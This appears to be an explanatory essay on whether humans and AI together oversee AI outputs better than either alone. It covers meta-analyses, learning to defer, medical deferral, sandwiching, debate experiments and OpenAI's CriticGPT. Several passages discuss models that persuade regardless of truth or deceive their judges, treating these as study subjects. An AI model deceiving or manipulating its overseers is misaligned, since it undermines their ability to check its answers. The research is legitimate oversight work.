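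The result by task type is discouraging for oversight, because marking an output as right or wrong is a decision task. The advantage for creation tasks is uncertain, because it rests on 34 effect sizes and its interval includes zero. Vaccaro and colleagues think people working with AI do better on creation tasks because the AI can take over the routine parts. In most of the decision tasks, the human and the AI each made the whole decision. Only three experiments assigned separate subtasks to the human and the AI in advance. Their average effect was +0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, so they are weak evidence on whether dividing the work helps.

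The experiments also differ in ways that the overall average doesn't show. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that sampling error accounts for only about 2% of the variation between results. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on scalable oversight, notes that the overall loss disappears when the analysis covers only studies from 2022 and 2023. Many of the experiments also used a single accuracy score, which gives no extra credit to a human who prevents rare but very serious errors.

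The baseline, which is the higher of the human's and the AI's measured scores, is slightly too demanding when the two are about equally good. The higher score tends to be the one inflated by chance, so a combination can appear worse than the baseline when it is really just as good. This bias can't explain losses of half a standard deviation where the AI is clearly better than the human.

### Experiments with generative AI

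Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's 2024 review covered mostly older kinds of AI, and they hoped that generative AI would do better. They tested this in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), using AI agents to search the literature, read the papers and extract the numbers under a plan registered in advance. The agents included only peer-reviewed experiments with generative AI, and found 1,955 effect sizes in 420 papers.

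Human-AI combinations again beat humans alone, by 0.53, and again fell short of the better of the two alone, by 0.35. Almost none of the studies appeared in the earlier review, so this is a replication. But the 0.35 figure comes from only 171 effect sizes in 54 experiments, because most researchers never measured the AI alone. Leaving out eight experiments with unusual results reduces the shortfall to 0.20. Combinations did better when the human and the AI handled different parts of the work, but this finding comes from comparing different experiments, and the analysis did not correct for testing many such factors.

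The automated method adds some uncertainty. A second AI model rechecked 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 83% of the decisions about which papers to include after a full reading, and found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes. The researchers did the human checks themselves, on equally small samples.

A 2024 trial with 50 physicians shows how the loss can arise when people gain almost nothing from access to a more accurate language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians with access to the model had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, compared with 74% for those using conventional resources. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the conventional-resources group.

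### When combining can help

In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) tested how well human and AI judgements could perform together when a statistical model combined them, instead of a person weighing the AI's advice. They had 145 people sort distorted photographs into 16 categories and rate their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image classifiers labelled the same 4,800 images, and the model then combined the answers.

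The model treats each judge as receiving a noisy signal for every possible label, with a stronger signal on average for the correct one. Let h and m be the strengths of the human's and the machine's signals relative to their noise, and let ρ be the correlation between the two. In the simplest case, where both have the same amount of noise, the strength r of the combined signal is given by:

r² = (h² + m² − 2ρhm) / (1 − ρ²)

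A stronger combined signal means higher accuracy. Subtracting the machine's own contribution, m², shows what the human adds:

r² − m² = (h − ρm)² / (1 − ρ²)

This is never negative, because a rule based on both strengths and the correlation can give the weaker source no weight, so on average it does at least as well as the better source alone. The human adds nothing when h = ρm, for instance when the correlation is 0.5 and the human's signal is half as strong as the machine's. The losses in the meta-analyses therefore show that people combined human and AI judgements badly, and the human judgements may still have had value.

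Steyvers and colleagues required a human-machine pair to beat both a pair of humans and a pair of machines, a more demanding baseline than the better of the human or the machine alone. This is a fair test for someone deciding whether to add a person or a second model. The human-machine pairs had an advantage because their signals were correlated at about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 for two humans or two machines.

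That advantage compensates for only a limited difference in ability. To predict where complementarity would occur, Steyvers and colleagues used correlations of 0.33 for mixed pairs, 0.62 for pairs of humans and 0.71 for pairs of machines. With those values, the formula predicts that a mixed pair will outperform two humans or two machines only when the machine's signal is between about 0.8 and 1.4 times as strong as the human's. Above that range, a second machine is more useful than a person. If human and machine signals were uncorrelated, the range would widen to between about 0.5 and 2.4.

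Asking people how confident they were also helped. On the most distorted images, combining only the labels gave 63.6% accuracy, and adding people's confidence ratings raised this to 68.6%. On the least distorted images, the gain was under one percentage point.

*Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2024) identifies two reasons why human and AI signals differ. With information asymmetry, one party has information the other lacks, as when a doctor has spoken to the patient and the AI has only the scan. With capability asymmetry, both have the same information but differ in what they can do with it. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* reports an example of capability asymmetry, in which radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the model was better at diagnosing early liver fibrosis.

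The distinction matters in oversight because the two sources require different designs. A reviewer who knows what the user wanted has an information advantage, which could disappear if someone wrote that knowledge into the AI judge's instructions. A capability advantage is harder to transfer but harder to create deliberately. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* reports limited success in prompting models to make errors opposite to people's.

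### Learning to defer

Routing avoids the problem of people combining judgements badly, because a rule decides whether to use the human's answer or the AI's. The simplest approach starts from selective prediction, where a model withholds its low-confidence answers. But selective prediction doesn't account for what happens to the withheld items. If a human handles them, the human's accuracy on those items matters as much as the AI's.

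Learning to defer takes both into account. For an item x, let pH(x) be the human's chance of being right and pA(x) the AI's. If the only aim is accuracy, the best rule is:

send x to the human if pH(x) > pA(x)

If human time is costly, the human's chance of being right must exceed the AI's by some margin. A developer can't observe either probability directly, so they estimate both from past items where the human's answer, the AI's answer and the correct answer are all known.

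A common shortcut is to send to a person every item on which the AI's confidence falls below a threshold. If people were equally accurate on all items and the AI's confidence matched its accuracy, this would be the best rule, with the threshold set at the human accuracy rate. It still works when human accuracy varies, as long as it varies less from item to item than the AI's does. It fails when the items that are hard for the AI are just as hard for people.

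Suppose 100 items fall into three groups, and the AI reports the same low confidence on the second and third.

| Items | AI confidence | AI right | Human right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 routine items | high | 57 | 48 |
| 20 with ambiguous wording | low | 12 | 16 |
| 20 with long calculations | low | 12 | 8 |
| Total | | 81 | 72 |

A confidence threshold sends all 40 low-confidence items to the human, who gets four more of the ambiguous items right than the AI does but four fewer of the calculations, so the combination scores 81, the same as the AI alone. A rule that also uses the type of item sends only the ambiguous ones and scores 85. If people had been right on 15 of the 20 calculations, sending all 40 items would have been the best choice, and both rules would have scored 88.

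Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed how to learn such a rule from examples of an expert's decisions. They train a classifier, which answers, together with a rejector, which decides whether to defer. They want to minimise the error rate of the whole system, counting the expert's error when the rejector defers and the classifier's otherwise. Standard training methods can't minimise a count of errors directly, so Mozannar and Sontag replace it with a smoother function. In effect, "defer" becomes an additional label that counts as correct on examples the expert got right. They proved that this replacement is consistent, meaning that with enough data and a sufficiently flexible model, minimising it leads to the best rule.

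Training a classifier together with the router that decides when to ask a person also changes what the classifier learns. In *Learning to Complement Humans*, Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020) trained models to maximise the team's performance instead of their own accuracy, so that the models would concentrate on cases people find difficult and ask for human input where they are weak. In tests on scientific discovery and medical diagnosis, the resulting teams outperformed both people and machines alone. According to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, this matters most for models with limited capacity, which cannot avoid some errors but can learn to make them on cases people handle well. Someone overseeing a large language model usually has to use the AI judge as it is and train only the router.

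The choice of signal also affects how much work people have to do. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, added an estimate of diagnostic uncertainty to a deferral system. The system deferred 36% of patients with the estimate and 69% without it, while diagnosing fluid around the lungs equally well.

### Deferring medical scans to clinicians

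Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, tested deferral on medical scans. *Nature Medicine* published the study in 2023. Their system, CoDoC, leaves the diagnostic AI unchanged and uses only the confidence score it gives each scan. It works in four steps:

1. Collect past cases with the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and the true result, such as a biopsy.
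2. Estimate how the scores are distributed when the clinician is right or wrong about patients with and without the disease, smoothing the estimates because confirmed cases are rare.
3. Decide how much weight to give missed disease relative to false alarms.
4. Defer to the clinician in the range of scores where, with that weighting, the clinician does better than the AI.

The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women in England, 414 of whom had a biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months. In the UK, two readers examine each mammogram and a third may settle disagreements. Sensitivity is the share of cancers found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer who are correctly cleared.

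| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC and first reader, favouring sensitivity | 72.6% | 91.8% |
| CoDoC and first reader, favouring specificity | 64.4% | 96.5% |
| CoDoC and double reading, favouring sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC and double reading, favouring specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |

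The approach in the last row is better than double reading on both measures. For these women, it produces about 200 fewer false alarms and finds three more cancers, while human readings per case fall from 2.1 to 0.7. Dvijotham and colleagues report a 25% reduction in false alarms, although the specificities in the table imply about 20%.

Other rows involve a trade-off. When CoDoC defers to the first reader and favours sensitivity, it finds about 32 more cancers than the AI alone but raises about 530 more false alarms. Dvijotham and colleagues describe the specificity here as "non-inferior", but their test allows it to be up to five percentage points lower. Whether this counts as complementarity depends on how much worse a missed cancer is than a false alarm.

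The results for tuberculosis were more mixed. Dvijotham and colleagues used chest X-rays from 23,954 people in Dhaka, half of them for testing. All five commercial AI systems they studied were more accurate than the radiologists. Deferring some cases to radiologists still raised specificity for three of the systems, by 1.7 to 5.0 points, without making sensitivity significantly worse. So a less accurate human can improve a more accurate AI's results if a rule chooses which cases go to the human.

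Deferral brought no improvement for the two strongest systems. To find out whether a better rule could have helped, Dvijotham and colleagues trained CoDoC on the test cases and let it defer in up to ten separate score ranges. Even with this unfair advantage, it barely improved on the AI alone, so no rule based only on those systems' confidence scores would have been useful. The radiologists may still have had something to add, because a router that also used the X-ray might separate cases with the same score, as in the example with ambiguous wording and calculations.

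All of these figures come from simulations using opinions that clinicians had already recorded. Google DeepMind (2023) describes the medical settings as hypothetical. Radiologists who received only the scans an AI could not classify with confidence might read them differently, since their cases would be harder on average and they would know why they had received them.

### How far the findings apply to oversight

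Reviewing a model's output is usually less clear-cut than these tasks. Each photograph had one correct label out of 16, and a biopsy could eventually confirm a cancer. A reviewer may have to judge a long answer with no agreed verdict, but learning to defer requires many past cases with known answers. The cases in the medical study also didn't change in response to the rule, whereas a model's outputs can change when developers train it on the combined verdicts.

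Most of the AI systems in the 2024 review were also much weaker than current language models. When an AI judge is more accurate than the reviewer, the loss of 0.54 is a better guide than the overall average, at least if the reviewer sees the AI's verdict and has the final say. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* adapts Steyvers and colleagues' method to language models, using how predictable a text is to the model as the measure of its confidence. But the correlation of 0.4 came from image classifiers classifying distorted photographs, so researchers have to measure it again for people and language models judging text.

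Most of this research also treats human ability as fixed. Deferral rules estimate it from past decisions, and most experiments give people little chance to improve. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 review. The typical study had one session of about 30 items and no practice, and only ten of the 74 papers gave participants feedback on which answers were right.

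Human-AI combinations scored 0.12 above the better of the human or the AI alone in studies with feedback, and 0.17 below it in studies without. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its advice. But neither average was clearly different from zero, and no study directly compared people with and without feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the gap. In three studies for which Berger and colleagues had item-by-item data, people learned over time to follow the AI when it was more accurate, but only if they had informative signals to learn from.

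If feedback does cause the improvement, oversight teams could provide it by mixing outputs with known answers into reviewers' ordinary work. But these outputs would tend to be the easiest to check, and reviewers might learn to trust the AI on them without learning when to doubt it on harder ones.

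## Human judges in conversation and debate with a model that knows more

In older research on human-AI decisions, people typically received a model's prediction and then decided for themselves. A language model can also answer questions, quote its evidence and argue for either side. AI safety researchers have tested whether these abilities help people reach correct answers when the model has more knowledge than they do but isn't reliable.

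### Sandwiching

If a model outperforms every human at a task, nobody can tell whether its overseers judged it correctly. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching as a way around this problem. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than laypeople but less capable than experts. The laypeople use the model to reach answers they trust, without help from the experts. The experts then check those answers. If laypeople with the model come close to the experts, the same method might work on tasks where nobody can check the answers.

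Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tried a simplified version at Anthropic. Participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and answer keys replaced the experts. The participants answered multiple-choice questions from two datasets. MMLU consists of exam questions, many of which require specialist knowledge, and QuALITY asks about stories of around 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes for each QuALITY question, too little time to read the story, while the model received the whole text.

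| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, answering directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People alone, combined by vote | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| People with the model, combined by vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

In the best prompting method, the model wrote out its reasoning 20 times and a scoring model picked the most promising attempt. Individuals with the model's help scored about ten points higher than this method on both tasks, and much higher than individuals without help. These results are consistent with complementarity, which means that assisted people do better than both people alone and the model alone. The assisted individuals closed about two-fifths of the gap between the best model result and the experts.

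The averages leave out two of the ten participants, one from each group of five, who scored far higher than the rest without any help (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY). Bowman and colleagues excluded them because sandwiching requires people who are weaker than the model. That is reasonable for their purpose, but each of them, working alone, outscored the assisted participants, even when the assisted participants decided answers by vote. The experiment shows that a model can help people who know less than it does, but not that this is better than finding a more capable person.

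The samples were also small. Each of the four participants answered 100 questions with the model and a different 100 without it. The sampling error would be largest if all four always gave the same answers, and even then it would be about 8.5 points in either direction, so chance is unlikely to explain a ten-point gain on both tasks. But because people answered different questions with and without help, the results can't fill in the four-cell table or show which of the model's errors people corrected.

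How much people contributed also depends on how well the model could have done alone with better prompting. Participants learned to ask about each answer option as a separate true-or-false question, clearing the conversation between questions to see whether the model contradicted itself. Bowman and colleagues suggest that such strategies could be automated. On QuALITY, participants also asked the model for quotations and looked them up in the story. Checking quotations is more clearly a human contribution, although a stronger model might not need the help.

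After every question, participants saw the correct answer, which real overseers usually can't see. This feedback could have taught them when to trust the model, which would fit Berger and colleagues' finding that human-AI combinations did better in studies with feedback. But participants' accuracy with the model rose by only 0.7 points between the first and second halves of the experiment, so any learning must have happened early or had little effect.

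The model also made people more confident than they should have been. Average confidence rose from 54% to 80% on MMLU and from 38% to 75% on QuALITY. When the combined vote had the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY. Participants sometimes accepted plausible false claims because they lacked the knowledge to check them.

### Debate and consultancy

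One response to this problem is to have a second model challenge the first. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as an oversight method in 2018. Two equally capable models argue for opposing answers, and a judge who knows less than they do picks the winner. Developers could train models to win these debates. The method relies on the assumption that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which would make honesty the best strategy against a capable opponent. An AI critic also points out faults, but in a debate the judge hears the other model's reply.

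*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) compares debate with "consultancy", in which a single consultant argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time, and the judge asks questions before deciding. Consultancy is meant to represent a worst case of training on human ratings, in which a model has learned to persuade people whether or not it is right.

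Consultancy is a useful test of how easily one persuasive adviser can mislead a judge, but a poor substitute for an AI-alone baseline. A judge who always agrees with the consultant scores exactly 50%, because the experimenters told the consultant to defend the wrong answer half the time. The same model might be right far more often if they asked it the question directly. If judges do better after debate than after consultancy, debate is the better of these two ways to use an unreliable model, but that doesn't establish complementarity.

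### Debates about stories, 2022 to 2024

Four papers tested debate with human judges, using stories from QuALITY and two possible answers per question. Only the most recent measured how well an AI did alone.

| Debaters | Judge's handicap | No arguments | Consultancy | Debate | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human writers, one turn (2022) | 90 seconds with the story | 73.3% | not tested | 71.7% | not tested |
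| Human writers, two turns (2022) | 5 minutes with the story | 74.8% | not tested | 72.2% | not tested |
| Skilled human debaters (2023) | Story hidden | about 50% | 74% | 84% | not tested |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Story hidden | about 50% | 80% | 78% | not tested |
| GPT-4-Turbo (2024) | Story hidden | 60% | 78% | 88% | 92.5% |

The first result was negative. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues paid 14 professional writers to read the stories and argue for a right or wrong answer, supported by short quotations. Judges had 90 seconds to read what they could of the story and the arguments. The table covers the questions with the most tempting wrong answers, about half the total. On these, judges scored 68.0% with the story alone and 73.3% when they also saw the quotations. Adding the arguments to the quotations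 did not help further, and judges scored 71.7%.

In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added counter-arguments so that the writers could answer each other. They also gave judges five minutes and kept only the more accurate half of the judges from a pilot. Judges were still slightly less accurate with the arguments than with the quotations alone, although the difference was not statistically significant. Encouraging judges to abstain when unsure didn't make the arguments useful either.

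Both studies compare assisted judges with judges who saw the same quotations but no arguments, so they are good tests of whether arguments improve human judgement. They can't establish complementarity, because no AI took part as a debater or judge.

Michael and colleagues changed the set-up by hiding the story from the judge completely. Most of their 19 participants were experienced competitive debaters, who took turns as judges and debaters. Debaters could read the whole story and reveal short passages, which the software marked as genuine quotations. Judges decided when to stop, and their score depended on their confidence and on how long they had taken:

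score = log₂(probability given to the correct answer) − 0.05 × number of extra rounds

A judge who immediately answered 50% and stopped would score −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates between humans but −1.24 with human consultants, so only debate was better than an immediate 50% answer once the penalty for time was included. Debate's ten-point advantage in accuracy was narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.04).

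When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate and consultancy did not differ significantly. One reason is that GPT-4 was bad at lying. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and only 74% when it argued for the right one, whereas dishonest human consultants fooled judges 40% of the time. Michael and colleagues conclude that debate should become more useful as models get better at deception, but this relies on skilled human debaters being a good guide to how future models will argue.

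Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* that human judges were ten percentage points more accurate after debates between AI debaters than after consultancy, and 28 points more accurate than judges who saw only the question. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another model chose the most persuasive. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference. In tests with AI judges, more persuasive debaters led to more correct verdicts, while more persuasive consultants led to fewer.

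When GPT-4-Turbo was given the story and asked the questions directly, it answered 92.5% correctly. Human judges reached 88% after debate, so the debates did not produce complementarity. Each human judge saw only 47 test questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but there is no sign that people improved on the model's own accuracy.

However, the model that scored 92.5% was trying to answer correctly. Human judges reached 88% even though one of the two debaters was always arguing for the wrong answer. If an overseer can't tell whether a model is being honest, a method that works against a dishonest debater may be preferable to direct answers, even if those are usually more accurate. The experiment partly supports this, but Khan and colleagues caution that they used models trained to be honest and told them which side to take. A model with its own reasons to deceive might behave differently.

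### Why hiding the story matters

Hiding the story from the judge creates what Hemmer and colleagues call information asymmetry, which a single quotation can remove. If the question is why a character left the ship and the honest debater quotes the sentence that explains it, the judge understands that sentence as well as the debater does. In Michael and colleagues' human debates, judges saw an average of 3.5% of the story.

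Capability asymmetry is harder to remove. Suppose a judge has the whole of a mathematical proof and reads two models' opposing arguments about whether it is valid. One argument is that the twelfth step fails, and the other is that the step follows from a known theorem. Quoting the step doesn't help if the judge can't follow it, and each model's explanation may be as hard to check as the proof. This is closer to the problem of overseeing a model that can do things people can't.

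Some evidence suggests that much of the benefit came from the quotations rather than the arguments. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges were considerably more accurate when they saw only the quotations than when they also saw the arguments. The judges did worse with arguments but no quotations, since a debater could more easily make things up. Parrish and colleagues had found a similar pattern in people, who benefited from quotations but not from arguments. Khan and colleagues say that their results apply only where debaters can provide evidence that the judge can verify.

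Hiding the story also makes any assistance look good, because judges without assistance can do little better than guess. In ordinary use, someone could give the judge the story. People with unlimited time to read get at least 89% of these questions right, slightly more than judges get after reading a debate. Debate would still save time if the source were a large archive, but the benefit would then come from the model finding the relevant passages.

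### Debates about contested claims and unfamiliar science

More recent experiments have asked people about real claims they may already have opinions about. Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study includes a one-turn debate, and two other studies focus on people who start with mistaken beliefs.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested 68 people on claims about COVID-19, such as whether cloth masks filter less well than surgical ones. Half held mainstream views of the pandemic and half were sceptical. GPT-4o argued for or against each claim using reference sources. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) recruited 507 people for experiments on ten little-known scientific and technological developments. The debater, Claude Opus 4.5, had more knowledge and ability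 than the judges but no sources that they lacked. Both studies recorded people's answers before and after they saw the model's arguments.

| | COVID-19 claims | Science and technology |
|---|---|---|
| Human judges before debate | 63.2% | 41.3% |
| Human judges after debate | 70.1% | 57.6% |
| Human judges before consultancy | 61.4% | 51.3% |
| Human judges after consultancy | 60.0% | 48.8% |
| AI judges | 69.8% to 78.5%, after debate | 85% to 93%, before debate |

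In Rahman and colleagues' study, debate improved accuracy by about seven points both for people with mainstream views and for sceptics. Consultancy also improved sceptics' accuracy but reduced the mainstream group's, so debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points for the mainstream group and 4.7 for sceptics. Rahman and colleagues report that debate helped the mainstream group most, but this appears to reflect the harm consultancy did to that group.

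Their results also make it possible to estimate how people would do with a consultant that is right more than half the time. When the consultant argued for the correct answer, judges finished with the right answer in 84% of sessions, and when it argued for the wrong one, in 37%. If a consultant is right in a share c of cases and judges treat it the same way:

judge's accuracy = 0.84c + 0.37(1 − c)

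The judge then does better than both the consultant and an unaided person (61%) only if the consultant is right between about 52% and 70% of the time. By this estimate, the range for complementarity is narrow when people are as easily misled as these judges were. With a consultant that is right 90% of the time, the judge would reach 79% accuracy and would do better by copying the consultant's answers. People would probably learn to trust such a reliable consultant more, which would raise their accuracy but also make them less likely to notice its mistakes.

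Debate also gave people a better idea of when they were right. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate, only slightly better than always saying 50%, and 0.335 after consultancy, which is worse.

The AI judges in this study, which also read debates, were right 69.8% of the time without special instructions, about the same as people. When Rahman and colleagues told them to take on personas with the beliefs and backgrounds of different kinds of people, they were right 78.5% of the time. This was the best result without a human, and it was higher than the accuracy of human judges with debate.

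### How much debate helped on unfamiliar science

Judges in Carro and colleagues' study gained 16 points after a debate, but part of that gain could have come from guessing, because they started below 50% on questions with two options. Random guessing would have raised their score by nearly nine points on average. Their correct answers rose from 38 to 53 out of 92, and the final score is not clearly better than chance. A second group, who read a debate and then discussed it with one another, gives more convincing evidence. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0%, which guessing wouldn't explain. That increase alone was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but the two results together suggest that debate helped.

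Combining several people's judgements also helped. When Carro and colleagues grouped judges and weighted their votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion had no further benefit, and accuracy stayed at around 62% in the group that talked after reading the debate.

None of these methods made people nearly as accurate as the AI judges. Five models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic answered 85% to 93% of the questions correctly before reading any debate. Even Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, scored 72.3% before reading the debates, and 47.5% after. The paper's title correctly says that people corrected themselves more than most AI judges did, but the stronger AI judges had few mistakes to correct. A developer would get much better answers to these questions by asking one of the stronger models directly.

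The comparison is somewhat unfair to people. Carro and colleagues balanced their sample so that about half the participants began with a false belief about the topic, while the AI judges had no such handicap. When instructions gave half the AI judges the same false beliefs, their accuracy before debate fell to between 50% and 54%. The relevant facts were also probably in the models' training data, which wouldn't be true of a new discovery. These are good reasons not to treat the 30-point gap as a general measure of human and AI ability. But a developer has no reason to give an AI judge false beliefs, so the higher scores without them are the relevant baseline for these questions.

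People were more accurate when they were more confident. Across the two groups that read debates, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 75.0% when Carro and colleagues kept only answers given with at least 85% confidence, about a quarter of the total. That was below the stronger AI judges' average accuracy, but these averages don't show whether a router could still gain from people's confident answers.

Carro and colleagues also had people join a discussion with two AI models after reading a debate. Human accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which was not statistically significant. However, the experimenters had assigned the two models to opposite answers, so the discussion was closer to a second debate than to a panel of human and AI judges. Combining people's answers with the models' own verdicts would test complementarity more directly.

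## AI critics that help people find bugs in code

An AI critic reads an output and points out possible flaws, and a person decides which objections are right. The method relies on flaws being easier to confirm than to find. For example, a reader may not notice that a summary omits a character's death, but can quickly confirm this once a critic mentions it.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested at OpenAI whether AI critiques help people find flaws in summaries of stories and articles. They trained a model on human-written critiques and showed people up to eight of its critiques. People with this help wrote about 50% more critiques. Some summaries contained a flaw that the writer had deliberately made hard to detect, and people found it 45% of the time with help and 27% without.

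The people who wrote these misleading summaries judged 71% of the assisted critiques valid, about the same as the 73% for unassisted ones. But assisted people wrote more critiques, so the number of invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. These results compare assisted people with unassisted people, the weaker of the two baselines for complementarity.

### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

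Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to code. Its critic, CriticGPT, is a version of GPT-4 that comments on Python code written by ChatGPT. OpenAI trains ChatGPT on ratings from paid contractors, who may miss bugs in its code.

Training a critic runs into the same problem, because people also have to rate the critiques. They may be unable to tell whether an obscure objection is right, and they may not notice a bug that the critic missed. McAleese and colleagues therefore had contractors plant bugs, so that the raters knew about at least one real fault in each program:

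1. A contractor edits one of ChatGPT's answers to add a subtle bug. In one example, the original code creates several separate lists, and the edited code repeats a single list, so that changing one changes them all.
2. The contractor describes the bug as if they had found it while reviewing the code.
3. The contractor checks that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts, and otherwise makes it harder to find.
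4. The contractor rates three AI critiques alongside their own description of the bug.
5. OpenAI trains a reward model to predict the ratings, and then trains the critic to write critiques that the reward model scores highly.

Most of the training data came from this procedure. Critics trained only on unedited code did much worse. McAleese and colleagues suspect this was because raters disagreed more when they had no known bug to look for.

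### How the critic trades missed bugs against invented ones

A critique can find a serious bug and also report one that doesn't exist. Raters therefore rated separately, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether each critique included the known bug, whether it missed any other severe problem, and whether it contained a trivial complaint or a fake problem. They also gave an overall rating. They compared four critiques of the same program at a time, without knowing who or what had written them.

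Longer critiques found more real bugs but also contained more invented ones. In the usual terms, they had higher recall (the share of real bugs that the critic reports) and lower precision (the share of reported bugs that are real). McAleese and colleagues controlled this trade-off with a search procedure. For each program, it generates 28 samples, forcing the critic to quote passages of code and comment on them, and selects the critique with the highest value of:

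reward model's score + length bonus × number of passages criticised

Suppose one critique criticises two passages and has a reward score of 2.0, while another criticises four and has a score of 1.5. With a length bonus of 0.1 per passage, the shorter critique has the higher total, 2.2 against 1.9. With a bonus of 0.4, the longer one does, 3.1 against 2.8. Developers can therefore change the bonus to get critiques of more or fewer passages without retraining the critic. In the main experiments, CriticGPT criticised four passages on average.

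### Contractors, CriticGPT and the two together

The human reviewers came from the pool of contractors who rated ChatGPT's answers. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and spent about 50 minutes on each review. In the team condition, their review form already contained CriticGPT's comments, which they could delete, edit or add to. McAleese and colleagues used both planted bugs and naturally occurring bugs that an earlier contractor had found in ChatGPT's code.

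CriticGPT caught far more of the planted bugs than contractors working alone, but it also reported more bugs that didn't exist. Contractors using CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones, although still more than unassisted contractors did.

This is partly because contractors often kept a comment unchanged or deleted it, and less often added one of their own. Deleting comments can remove invented bugs but can't increase the number of real bugs found.

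OpenAI's announcement, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), emphasises that people with CriticGPT outperform people without it 60% of the time. This again compares the team with the weaker baseline, people working alone. On naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred critiques from contractors using CriticGPT to unassisted contractors' critiques in 60.4% of comparisons, and preferred critiques from CriticGPT alone to the unassisted contractors' in 62.8%. The difference is within sampling error, so there is no sign that raters thought contractors improved CriticGPT's critiques overall.

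### Complementarity on two measures at once

People working with CriticGPT caught no more bugs than CriticGPT alone, so the case for complementarity depends on also counting how many bugs each one invented.

The team invented fewer bugs than CriticGPT did at its usual setting, but a developer could also reduce invented bugs without a human, by lowering the critic's length bonus. The fair comparison is therefore with the critic at all its settings. McAleese and colleagues made this comparison on naturally occurring bugs, counting trivial complaints together with invented bugs, and found that the team achieved a better combination of thoroughness and precision than the critic did at any setting.

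A developer could send half the programs to contractors and half to CriticGPT, which would produce results halfway between the two on both thoroughness and invented bugs. A team whose results fell in between would therefore be no better than splitting the work. The team of contractors and CriticGPT that McAleese and colleagues tested did better, because it was about as thorough as CriticGPT and invented fewer bugs. I think this counts as complementarity on the two measures taken together, although it is a weaker result than finding bugs that CriticGPT misses.

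Whether the team is the best choice still depends on how costly a false alarm is. Take 100 programs with one bug each, and let c be the cost of an invented bug relative to the benefit of catching a real one:

value = bugs caught − c × invented bugs

The figures below are made up for illustration.

| | Bugs caught | Invented bugs | Value if c = 0 | Value if c = 0.5 | Value if c = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
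| Contractor alone | 40 | 5 | 40 | 37.5 | 27.5 |
| Critic alone, long critiques | 80 | 50 | 80 | 55 | −45 |
| Critic alone, short critiques | 65 | 25 | 65 | 52.5 | 2.5 |
| Contractor with critic | 78 | 25 | 78 | 65.5 | 15.5 |

If false alarms do no harm, the critic with long critiques is best, because the contractor deletes two correct comments along with the invented ones. If a false alarm does half as much harm as a caught bug does good, the team is best. If it does two and a half times as much, the contractor should work alone. With these numbers, the team is best whenever this ratio, c, is between 0.08 and 1.9.

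The calculation leaves out the cost of the contractor's time. At 50 minutes per program, reviewing all 100 takes about 83 hours. When c is 0.5, the team's advantage over the critic alone is worth as much as finding 10.5 more bugs, so the developer should use the team only if the contractor's hours cost less than finding those bugs is worth.

### What a false alarm costs

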